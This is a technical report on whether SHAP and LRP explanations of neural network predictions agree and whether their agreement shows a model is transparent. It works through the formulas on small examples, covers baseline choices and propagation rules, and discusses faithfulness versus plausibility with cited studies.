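# Do SHAP and LRP explanations agree across samples, and does agreement show that a model is transparent?

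## What is claimed when SHAP and LRP are said to agree

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) are methods for explaining single predictions of a neural network. Both take one input, such as a brain scan, a heartbeat or a sentence, and give each part a number for how much it contributed to the network's output. Researchers often run such a method on a few inputs, draw the numbers in colour over each input, and conclude that the network is transparent. If a second method produces a similar picture, many treat that as confirmation. Whether it confirms anything depends on what the two methods compute and on which of several claims the similarity is meant to support.

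### A prediction and its heatmap

A neural network passes numbers that describe an input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In a classifier, the last layer holds one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Training sets the weights, often millions of them, by making small corrections based on labelled examples. Anyone with the model file can read every weight and still not know why the network classified a particular scan as a tumour. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) call such a classifier a black box for this reason in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the paper that introduced LRP.

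A reader can directly inspect the weights of a linear regression or the rules of a small decision tree. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "transparent" for models like these. They contrast them with post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after training, and which approximate the relation between input and output without exposing the model's internal structure. SHAP and LRP both produce post-hoc explanations.

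In this report, a sample is one input whose prediction someone wants to explain. The target score is the single output being explained, such as the score for "tumour" before the network converts its scores to probabilities. An attribution is the number a method assigns to one feature of the sample (a pixel, a word, a point in time) for its contribution to that score. A heatmap shows the attributions as colours over the sample, often red where a feature raised the score and blue where it lowered it.

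SHAP measures how a model's output changes when features are absent. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) took the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The method compares the output with and without a feature, repeats this with different combinations of the other features, and averages the differences to get the feature's attribution. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes applying this to a sentence by masking some of the words and recording how the output changes. Most networks cannot run on an input with missing values, so the user has to choose a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs that supplies those values. The attributions add up to the difference between the actual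 prediction and the baseline prediction.

LRP passes the target score back through the layers to the input, without removing any features. Each neuron divides the relevance it has received among the neurons that fed it, typically in proportion to their contributions. It must pass on everything it received, so the attributions add up to the target score, a principle that *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes as conservation. The formula for the division is called the propagation rule, and there are several. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy, and they showed that conservation alone does not guarantee a meaningful map. Their counterexample is a rule that conserves relevance but gives every feature the same sign as the prediction, so nothing in the image can count as evidence against the prediction. The LRP map of a sample therefore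 depends on which rule is used, just as its SHAP map depends on the baseline.

### Four meanings of consistency

Papers use the word "consistent" for at least four different findings. What separates them is what changes between the two maps under comparison.

| Name | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The method: SHAP for one map, LRP for the other | The sample and the network |
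| Recurrence across samples | The sample | The method and the network |
| Self-consistency | The random start of training, and so the learned weights | The method, the sample and the network's design |
| SHAP's consistency axiom | The model, in one prescribed way | The method and the sample |

The methods that agree most closely with each other can differ from the method whose own rankings are steadiest. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), which concerns the detection of depression from recordings of brain activity, reports agreement and steadiness separately. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, both based on gradients, agreed most closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.93 (a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings are identical). Occlusion, which covers parts of the input in turn, had the steadiest rankings. DeepSHAP, a fast version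 of SHAP for deep networks, agreed noticeably less with the other methods.

Some evaluation guides use "consistency" to mean self-consistency. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) uses it to mean that identical images should receive identical explanations, and recommends checking this on models trained from different starting weights or with the data in a different order. Neural networks often do badly on this check. In *Agree to Disagree* (2021), SHAP explanations changed between two training runs of the same network design but stayed very stable for support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of classifier. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) gives figures for SHAP on a deep network and a tree-based model over five runs. On one clinical dataset, the signs of the feature contributions agreed at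 a rate of 0.97 for the top feature, 0.75 for the top five and 0.41 for all features. Reporting only the top feature will therefore make the explanations look far more stable than they are across all features.

Such shifts may come from differences between the networks rather than from the explanation method. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned 200 language models with identical settings and different random seeds, kept a group whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and applied LRP only to texts on which all of them predicted the same label. Because LRP is deterministic, any difference between two models' maps of the same text must come from their weights.

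Lundberg and Lee proved that, within a broad class of attribution methods, only Shapley values satisfy three properties together, one of which they called "consistency". It means that if a model is changed so that a feature's effect on the output grows or stays the same, regardless of the other features, that feature's attribution must not fall. The axiom compares two models on one sample, so it doesn't establish agreement across samples or between methods, and it holds even if the network has learned meaningless patterns. Yet *DFU-GCNet*, a paper on classifying diabetic foot ulcers, says that SHAP guarantees "consistency in explanations". A clinician could easily take this to mean that similar wounds will get similar maps, which the axiom doesn't guarantee.

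The last of the four is recurrence across samples, which papers often report and which is the most likely to mislead. Sometimes a good map should recur. If every scan in a dataset has the tumour near the centre and the network uses the tumour, the map should highlight the centre every time. But a procedure that ignored the sample and printed one fixed blob would also highlight the centre every time. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) uses LRP to explain a network for brain recordings, then deletes features in order of relevance and measures how far the output falls. The average score was 0.804 with each sample's own map and 0.393 with one map averaged over many samples and applied to all of them. The fixed map lost about half the effect, though it did about as well as per-sample maps from a simpler gradient method.

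A map can also follow the sample closely and still reveal little about the network. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. The first version had a translucent watermark at a fixed place on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second had it on half of all images regardless of class, and the third had none. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark to classify images. Their AUROC (a measure of how well scores separate two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark no longer tracked the class. Clark and colleagues then explained test images with and without the watermark, using Gradient SHAP, two LRP rules and two other methods. All five methods marked the watermark as important, whichever version the network had trained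 on. The watermark's presence in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether it had been tied to a class in training accounted for at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network.

Only one of the three training sets taught the network to use the watermark, but someone who saw SHAP and LRP mark the same spot in heatmap after heatmap would probably conclude that all three had. The networks that had never seen a watermark also did slightly worse when half the test images carried one (0.87 against 0.90), so the watermark did disturb their output, and a map that marks it is not simply wrong about the computation. The mistake is to infer that training taught the network to rely on an area because that area affected the score.

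### Plausible maps and faithful maps

This reading misses the distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either one without the other. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

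Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to say whether an explanation matched it, they would not need the explanation. An expert can judge only whether the map fits what the model *should* have done, which is plausibility. Better decisions by users do not show faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

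The confusion between plausibility and faithfulness goes back to the papers that introduced SHAP and LRP. Jacovi and Goldberg cite the SHAP paper as an example of work that fails to distinguish the two. In it, Lundberg and Lee supported their method with user studies in which SHAP values matched human intuition better than rival methods did. In the LRP paper, Bach and colleagues wrote that an expert could use heatmaps to verify a classification decision "intuitively". An explanation that nobody can follow is of little use, but matching human intuition does not establish that an explanation is faithful to the model.

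Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. This claim can be tested, for example by erasing the marked parts and checking whether the prediction changes. They doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, and propose judging faithfulness by degree. A method may be faithful enough for a particular model and kind of input, and a useful finding about SHAP or LRP will usually be limited to such a case.

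### From two similar maps to a transparent model

The inference is easy to find in recent medical papers, though usually with a partner other than LRP. *Empirical Evaluation of Post Hoc Interpretability Methods for Clinical Trust* reports that SHAP maps of brain tumours align with those of Grad-CAM and LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one sample), and holds that this consistency improves interpretability. In *RetinoDeep*, on diabetic eye disease, the agreement between SHAP heatmaps and feature-importance plots "confirms" that the network relies on clinically relevant cues. Written out for SHAP and LRP, the argument runs:

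1. The heatmaps of some samples look sensible to a person who knows the subject.
2. On those samples, the SHAP map and the LRP map agree.
3. So the maps are right about what the network computed.
4. So the network is transparent.

The judgement that maps look sensible is evidence only if the samples were chosen before anyone saw the maps and the expected result was written down in advance. Otherwise, viewers will count the maps that fit and excuse the ones that don't. *RetinoDeep* dismisses a thin red band at the rim of a healthy retina as a lighting artefact with no influence on the final score, although red in a SHAP map means that the area raised the score. The problem is worse in *Multi-class classification of brain tumor using a ResNet101 backbone*, which treats high SHAP values "always centralized around the areas of abnormal tissue" as encouraging. The paper then explains that the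 values were computed on pooled internal features of the network, so the heatmaps looked right even though they do not represent the contributions of pixels. Even when the samples and expectations are fixed properly, sensible-looking maps show only that an explanation is plausible.

A claim that SHAP and LRP agree needs a numerical measure of how similar their maps are, and both maps must explain the same target score of the same network. It also needs a baseline that measures the similarity between SHAP and LRP maps from different samples. If the tumour is always near the centre of the image, the SHAP map of one patient may overlap well with the LRP map of another.

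Agreement between two methods is good evidence that their explanations are correct if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* makes this case for SHAP and LIME. They shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the disease stage, but for cirrhosis both picked out the same blood marker in the tree-based models. The paper calls that convergence informative because the two methods work in completely different ways. This argument is weaker for SHAP and LRP. Lundberg and Lee placed LRP in the same mathematical class as SHAP and described it as a special case of DeepLIFT, the method from which they built Deep SHAP. In the watermark experiment, both methods responded to the same conspicuous shapes. SHAP and LRP could therefore plausibly make the same mistake, and ruling that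 out takes separate evidence of faithfulness. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends comparison with other methods as one of several checks on LRP maps, along with tests that alter the input, regions marked by experts, and results on other architectures and datasets.

Disagreement between SHAP and LRP does not show that one map is wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each method makes its own assumptions about what absence means or what the network should conserve. Higgs and colleagues likewise place SHAP and LRP in separate families of methods for answering different questions, and that difference alone could make two faithful maps disagree.

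The last step moves from attributions, which each describe one prediction on one sample, to transparency, which is a property of the model. Higgs and colleagues call a model transparent if a person can read its trained structure. Sarpong and Commey similarly define interpretability as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Even if every heatmap were perfectly faithful, the network's millions of weights would be as unreadable as before. Concluding that the model is transparent therefore requires either a weaker definition of the word, such as some found in law, or a kind of evidence that heatmaps do not contain.

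This report starts with the formulas for SHAP and LRP, because under some settings they force the two methods to agree whatever the network has learned. It then covers how samples are chosen, how maps are read by eye and how agreement is measured. Next it describes three tests of faithfulness: replacing learned weights with random ones, removing the features that the maps mark, and running both methods on problems with a known answer. It uses all of this to judge how far agreement supports a claim that a model is transparent.

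## How SHAP and LRP compute their scores, and when they must agree

A network with two inputs is small enough to explain by hand, and it already shows why SHAP and LRP sometimes give the same numbers and sometimes opposite rankings. Take two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = h_1 - h_2$$

ReLU is an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The network has no biases, which are constants that a neuron adds to its weighted sum. For the sample $x = (2, 1)$, the hidden values are 3 and 1, so the target score is 2.

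Near this sample both neurons are active and the formula reduces to $f = 2x_2$, so a small change in $x_1$ has no effect. But setting $x_1$ to zero switches $h_2$ off and lowers the score from 2 to 1. One could reasonably say that $x_1$ contributed nothing or that it contributed something, and the methods below disagree in much the same way.

### Shapley values and the meaning of an absent feature

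The Shapley value of feature $i$, in the form that Lundberg and Lee use, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any subset that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change in output when $i$ is added to $S$. If the features are added one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ are added before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average effect on the output over all possible orders.

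Two features can be added in only two orders. If an absent feature takes the value zero, $v$ is 0 with no features, $f(2,0) = 0$ with $x_1$ alone, $f(0,1) = 1$ with $x_2$ alone, and 2 with both. If $x_1$ is added first, it contributes 0 and $x_2$ then contributes 2. If $x_2$ is added first, it contributes 1 and $x_1$ then contributes 1. Averaging each feature's contributions over the two orders gives 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$.

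Everything here depends on what "absent" means, and SHAP users have three options.

The simplest choice is a single fixed baseline, such as the zeros above. If the baseline is $(0, 1)$ instead, the Shapley values become $(1, 0)$. The second feature already equals its baseline value, so removing it changes nothing, and $x_1$ gets all the credit for raising the score from 1 to 2. Changing only the baseline has reversed the ranking.

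A second option is to fill in missing values from a set of background data and average the results. If the set holds just the two baselines above, the Shapley values are the average of the two answers, $(0.75, 0.75)$, and the features tie.

The third is the conditional expectation, which Lundberg and Lee use to define SHAP values. Here $v(S)$ is the average output over inputs that share the sample's values for the features in $S$, so the present features carry information about the absent ones. Suppose the data contain only two inputs, $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, in equal numbers. Then $x_1 = 2$ implies $x_2 = 1$, and vice versa. Either feature alone fixes the score at 2, so the conditional Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5)$. Using the same two inputs as background data gives $(0.25, 0.75)$, because that method also evaluates the network at $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which never occur in the data.

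Sarpong and Commey point out that the conditional and background definitions generally coincide only when the features are independent. Neighbouring pixels, successive points in a heartbeat and words in a sentence are far from independent. But conditional expectations are hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee approximate them by assuming independence, which again means using background data. If they also assume that the model is linear, they can use a single baseline, the average input. Most SHAP heatmaps use one of these two approximations.

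### How SHAP methods approximate the formula

The exact formula requires the model's output for every subset of features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, which have about a million subsets. A small image of a handwritten digit is far over that limit, with 784 pixels.

Kernel SHAP treats the model as a closed box. It switches features on and off in many combinations, records each output, and fits a linear model to the results by weighted least squares. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee found the weights for which this regression gives exact Shapley values when it covers every combination. With $M$ features, a combination that keeps $k$ of them gets the weight

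$$\pi(k) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M - k)}$$

For ten features, a combination with one or nine features present gets 70 times as much weight as a combination with five. In practice the software can only try a sample of the combinations, so the attributions vary from run to run. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain digit images.

Partition-based SHAP reduces the number of combinations by grouping features in a tree. For an image, the SHAP library can build this tree by repeatedly splitting the picture in half. It switches whole blocks on and off and divides each block's credit between its parts. The resulting scores are Owen values, which adapt the Shapley value to players who belong to groups and generally differ from plain Shapley values. If the software reaches the user's limit on model evaluations before the blocks are single pixels, it spreads each block's credit evenly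 over its pixels. Flat rectangles in such a heatmap may therefore reflect this limit rather than the network.

Deep SHAP gets its speed from DeepLIFT, which compares every neuron's value for the sample with its value for a reference input. For an activation function, it computes the ratio of the change in output to the change in input:

$$m = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}$$

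where $z$ is the neuron's weighted sum for the sample and $\bar z$ its weighted sum for the reference. Deep SHAP multiplies these ratios and the weights backwards through the layers, then multiplies the result by each feature's distance from the reference. With several references it averages the results.

In the two-input network with a zero reference, the weighted sums go from 0 to 3 and from 0 to 1, and both ratios are 1. The multiplier is $1 - 1 = 0$ for $x_1$ and $1 + 1 = 2$ for $x_2$. This gives attributions of $(0, 2)$, while the exact values are $(0.5, 1.5)$. Deep SHAP never evaluates the network at $(0, 1)$, where $h_2$ switches off, so it misses the effect that gives $x_1$ its exact attribution of 0.5. The network is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's description of Deep SHAP as exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline. Lundberg and Lee make the weaker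 claim that the underlying method approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the deep model is linear.

Gradient SHAP uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes. It picks a baseline $b$ from the background data and a random point on the straight line from $b$ to the sample, and averages over many such picks:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{b,\,\alpha}\!\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\right], \qquad \alpha \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

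With one fixed baseline, Gradient SHAP is Integrated Gradients. The gradient of the small network is $(0, 2)$ everywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$, so Gradient SHAP also gives $(0, 2)$.

Kernel SHAP with every combination of features thus gives $(0.5, 1.5)$, while Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP give $(0, 2)$ for the same sample and baseline. If a paper reports only "SHAP values", readers cannot tell which of these methods produced them.

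### LRP's propagation rules

Write $R_i^{(l)}$ for the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$. LRP's conservation principle is then

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = f(x)$$

Let $a_i$ be the value of neuron $i$ in the lower layer and $w_{ij}$ its weight towards neuron $j$ in the layer above. Its contribution to $j$ is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides the relevance of $j$ in proportion to these contributions:

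$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

In the example, $h_1$ contributed +3 to the output and $h_2$ contributed −1, so they receive relevances of 3 and −1. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ contributed 2 and 1 to $h_1$, so they receive 2 and 1 from its relevance. They contributed 2 and −1 to $h_2$, which sum to 1, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for $x_1$ and +1 for $x_2$. The totals are 0 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$.

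The sum in the denominator can be close to zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and the shares then become enormous. The epsilon rule prevents this by pushing the denominator away from zero:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + b_j$$

where $b_j$ is the neuron's bias. The added term absorbs some relevance when the contributions to a neuron are weak or contradictory, as *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, explains. With $\varepsilon = 1$ in both layers, the example gives 0.33 and 0.83. These add up to 1.17, so 0.83 of the original score has disappeared. With a tiny $\varepsilon$ the loss is negligible here. Biases absorb relevance too. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that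 the attributions match the score exactly only if all biases are zero, and suggest setting them to zero as a test of whether an implementation is correct.

The gamma rule favours positive contributions. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, write it as

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} \bigl(z_{i'j} + \gamma z_{i'j}^{+}\bigr)}\,R_j$$

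where $z^{+}$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. At $\gamma = 0$ this is LRP-0. As $\gamma$ grows without limit it approaches the alpha1-beta0 rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^{+}}\,R_j$$

Alpha1-beta0 belongs to a family of rules that weight positive contributions by $\alpha = 1 + \beta$ and negative ones by $\beta$. In the example, it sends the whole score of 2 to $h_1$, because $h_2$ contributed negatively. The inputs contributed to $h_1$ in the ratio 2 to 1, so they receive 4/3 and 2/3. This reverses LRP-0's ranking. When the rule is used throughout a network, every feature's relevance is either zero or has the same sign as the score. The counterexample from Bach and colleagues has the same defect.

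The flat rule ignores the contributions and gives every input of a neuron the same share:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{1}{n_j}\,R_j$$

where $n_j$ is the number of inputs to neuron $j$. Practitioners use it mainly in the first layer of image networks, where it smooths the heatmap over the small patch of pixels that each neuron reads.

A composite rule combines several of these. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the final classification layer and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from a small patch of the layer below. Arras and colleagues observe that the epsilon rule works well for language, but that other rules suit convolutional layers better.

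The table collects the results for the sample $(2, 1)$, rounded to two decimals.

| Method and setting | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Exact Shapley, baseline (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Deep SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gradient SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| LRP-0 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| LRP epsilon, ε = 1 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
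| LRP gamma, γ = 0.25 | 0.61 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| LRP gamma, γ = 1 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| LRP alpha1-beta0 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| LRP composite: LRP-0, then flat in the first layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Depending on the rule and its settings, LRP can rank either feature first or score them equally. The gamma rule's ranking changes at a $\gamma$ of about 0.78, a value with no special significance for the network. At $\gamma = 0.25$, the rule comes close to the exact Shapley values, but only by coincidence on this sample. A researcher who tried several rules and reported the one that best matched SHAP could show good agreement for a range of networks.

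The rows measure different things. LRP-0 describes the linear function that the network applies around this sample, in which $x_1$ has no effect. The Shapley values with a zero baseline describe how the score changes when features are set to zero, and $x_1$ does affect the score then. Alpha1-beta0 is harder to defend as a ranking here, because it puts $x_1$ first even though setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the score from 2 to 0 and setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it only to 1. The rule tracks how positive contributions flow through the network, which may be of interest but is easy to mistake for importance.

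### LRP for transformers

These rules cover neurons that add up weighted inputs. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also multiply two quantities that both depend on the sample. In an attention layer, each word's representation becomes a mixture of the other words' representations, and the network computes the mixing weights from the sentence. LRP therefore needs a rule for dividing relevance between a mixing weight and the value it multiplies.

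Arras and colleagues describe two ways to divide relevance between the mixing weights and the values they multiply. In 2022, Ali and colleagues treated the mixing weights as constants, so that all the relevance goes to the values. They also treated the standard deviation as a constant in normalisation layers, which rescale a representation. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If a mixing weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the product has a relevance of 2, the older approach passes 2 to the value, while AttnLRP passes 1 to the weight and 1 to the value.

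AttnLRP then passes the relevance it assigns to the mixing weights back through the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It does this by multiplying each softmax input by its gradient. This step doesn't conserve relevance. Arras and colleagues defend it by arguing that a softmax can give a non-zero output when all its inputs are zero, so part of it behaves like a bias.

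Later work has mostly made these rules easier to run and applied them to other architectures. Arras and colleagues show that ordinary gradient software can compute both versions once the gradients of a few operations are modified, which is simpler and faster than replacing the backward step of every layer. Binder and colleagues mention recent uses of the gamma rule on transformers and on Mamba networks, an alternative to transformers for long sequences. In a comparison with SHAP, "LRP on a transformer" is an incomplete description, just as "SHAP values" is, because it doesn't specify whether any relevance flows through the attention weights.

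### Where the formulas coincide

In a linear model $f = \sum_i w_i x_i + c$, SHAP gives feature $i$ the value $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, where $b_i$ is the feature's baseline, and LRP-0 gives it $w_i x_i$. The two agree exactly if every baseline is zero. This is the case when SHAP uses the average input as its baseline and the user has standardised the data so that every feature averages zero.

For deeper networks, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved what the methods share. Both epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT compute a gradient by the usual chain rule, except that each replaces the slope of the activation function with a ratio. LRP uses $f(z)/z$, the activation's output divided by its input. DeepLIFT uses the change in output divided by the change in input, relative to the reference. Two identities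 follow, for a negligible $\varepsilon$:

- LRP equals Input×Gradient, the feature's value multiplied by its gradient, if every activation function is a ReLU. For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, which is also its slope.
- LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every activation function gives zero for an input of zero, as ReLU and tanh do.

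Lundberg and Lee state the second identity in another form, describing LRP as DeepLIFT with the reference values of all neurons fixed at zero. If the neurons have biases, this differs from using a zero input as the reference. Consider a single neuron $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ at $x = 3$, where the output is 2. LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator gives $x$ an attribution of 3, as does Input×Gradient, and assigns the remaining −1 to the bias. DeepLIFT with a zero input as reference gives $x$ an attribution of 2. The identity covers only LRP-0 and the epsilon rule, so it doesn't apply to papers that use alpha1-beta0.

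Deep SHAP treats a ReLU the same way DeepLIFT does. In a bias-free network of linear and ReLU layers, Deep SHAP with a single zero reference and LRP-0 therefore produce the same heatmap for every sample. The heatmaps would also match if the network were untrained, with random weights, or trained on random labels, so their perfect correlation would not be evidence of what the network had learned.

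Real networks usually have biases, and Deep SHAP users usually supply background data, so the identity seldom holds exactly. It still gives a reason to expect some similarity between the SHAP and LRP maps. A quick check is to compute Input×Gradient as well. If it matches the LRP map, as it must in a ReLU network with LRP-0, the comparison is really between SHAP and Input×Gradient.

Ancona and colleagues also found cases where the resemblance fails. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 for an input of zero, so $f(z)/z$ is about 50 at $z = 0.01$, although the slope there is only 0.25. On sigmoid networks, epsilon-LRP concentrated the relevance on a few features and failed to produce meaningful maps. In networks that multiply two signals, DeepLIFT's attributions no longer added up to the change in score. Attention layers contain such products, so Deep SHAP needs extra care on a transformer.

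Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, offer a broader common form. They expand the network's output around the baseline as a Taylor series, a sum of terms in powers and products of the features' distances from the baseline. (ReLU has a kink, so they use a smooth approximation of it.) Grouping the terms by the features they involve gives

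$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_i \psi(i) + \sum_{|S| > 1} J(S)$$

where $\psi(i)$ is the effect of feature $i$ on its own and $J(S)$ is the extra effect of the features in $S$ acting together. Each of the fourteen attribution methods can then be written as a weighted sum:

$$a_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_{|S| > 1} w_{i,S}\,J(S)$$

The methods differ only in their weights. The Shapley value gives each feature all of its own effect and an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

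In the two-input network with a zero baseline, $\psi(1) = 0$ and $\psi(2) = 1$. The interaction is $f(2,1) - f(2,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 1$. Exact Shapley values split it equally between the two features, which gives $(0.5, 1.5)$. Deep SHAP and LRP-0 in effect assign the whole interaction to $x_2$. They differ from the exact values only in how they divide this one unit, which neither feature produces alone.

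Deng and colleagues propose three conditions for a faithful division: a feature receives all of its own effect, only the features in an interaction share its effect, and their shares add up to the whole effect. Alpha1-beta0 fails on this example because it gives $x_2$ only 0.67, when the feature's own effect is 1. Under their general formula for the alpha-beta rule, features that push the score up can also receive credit for interactions among features that push it down.

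The formulas for LRP and Deep SHAP describe one step between adjacent layers, and errors can build up over several steps. Deng and colleagues list the same weights for Deep SHAP as for the exact Shapley value, yet the two differ in a network with a single hidden layer. The common form helps locate a disagreement, but methods with the same weights can still produce different heatmaps.

### How much the baseline changes a real map

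Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, tested how the baseline affects explanations in a climate problem. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of eight and five neurons, on simulated maps of yearly temperature, each with 10,512 grid cells. The network estimated the global mean temperature that results from forces such as greenhouse gases, excluding year-to-year fluctuations. Its average error on test data was 0.068°C. They then explained a single prediction, 15.4°C for a simulated 2022, with four baselines.

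| Baseline map | Network's output for it | Sum of attributions | Regions that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | about 15.4°C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

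With the zero baseline, the map shows why the network did not predict 0°C, which is mostly because the tropics and subtropics are warm. With the 1850–1880 baseline, it shows which regions made 2022 warmer than the nineteenth century. The Himalayas matter a great deal with the 1850–1880 baseline but hardly at all with the zero baseline, while many tropical regions show the opposite pattern.

Mamalakis and colleagues found that Deep SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave almost identical maps for each baseline. They attribute this to the simple network and the nearly linear task, which fits the algebra above. If they had compared Deep SHAP using the 1850–1880 baseline with Integrated Gradients using the zero baseline, the maps would have disagreed strongly because the baselines differed, not because either method was inaccurate.

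This is a particular danger for SHAP and LRP because LRP uses a baseline of zero unless the user modifies the method. Under the standard proportional rules, a feature with the value zero gets zero relevance, even if being zero matters a lot to the prediction. The meaning of zero depends on how the user prepared the data. Zero may mean black in an image, the training average in standardised data, or the freezing point of water in a Celsius temperature map. If someone converted that map to kelvin and adjusted the network's biases to compensate, the network would make the same predictions, but LRP-0 would produce a different heatmap.

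Mamalakis and colleagues think that classifiers need only one baseline, because the competing classes already define the comparison. They recommend an input that carries no information, for which the network gives every class the same probability. Such an input is not easy to find, as Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) show in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*. They trained a network to mark water in satellite radar images, using about 450 labelled images from eleven floods. They then replaced one patch of the image at a time and recorded how the predicted probability of water changed elsewhere in the image. This produces occlusion maps rather than SHAP or LRP maps, but SHAP also has to replace missing pixels, so it faces the same choice of what to replace them with.

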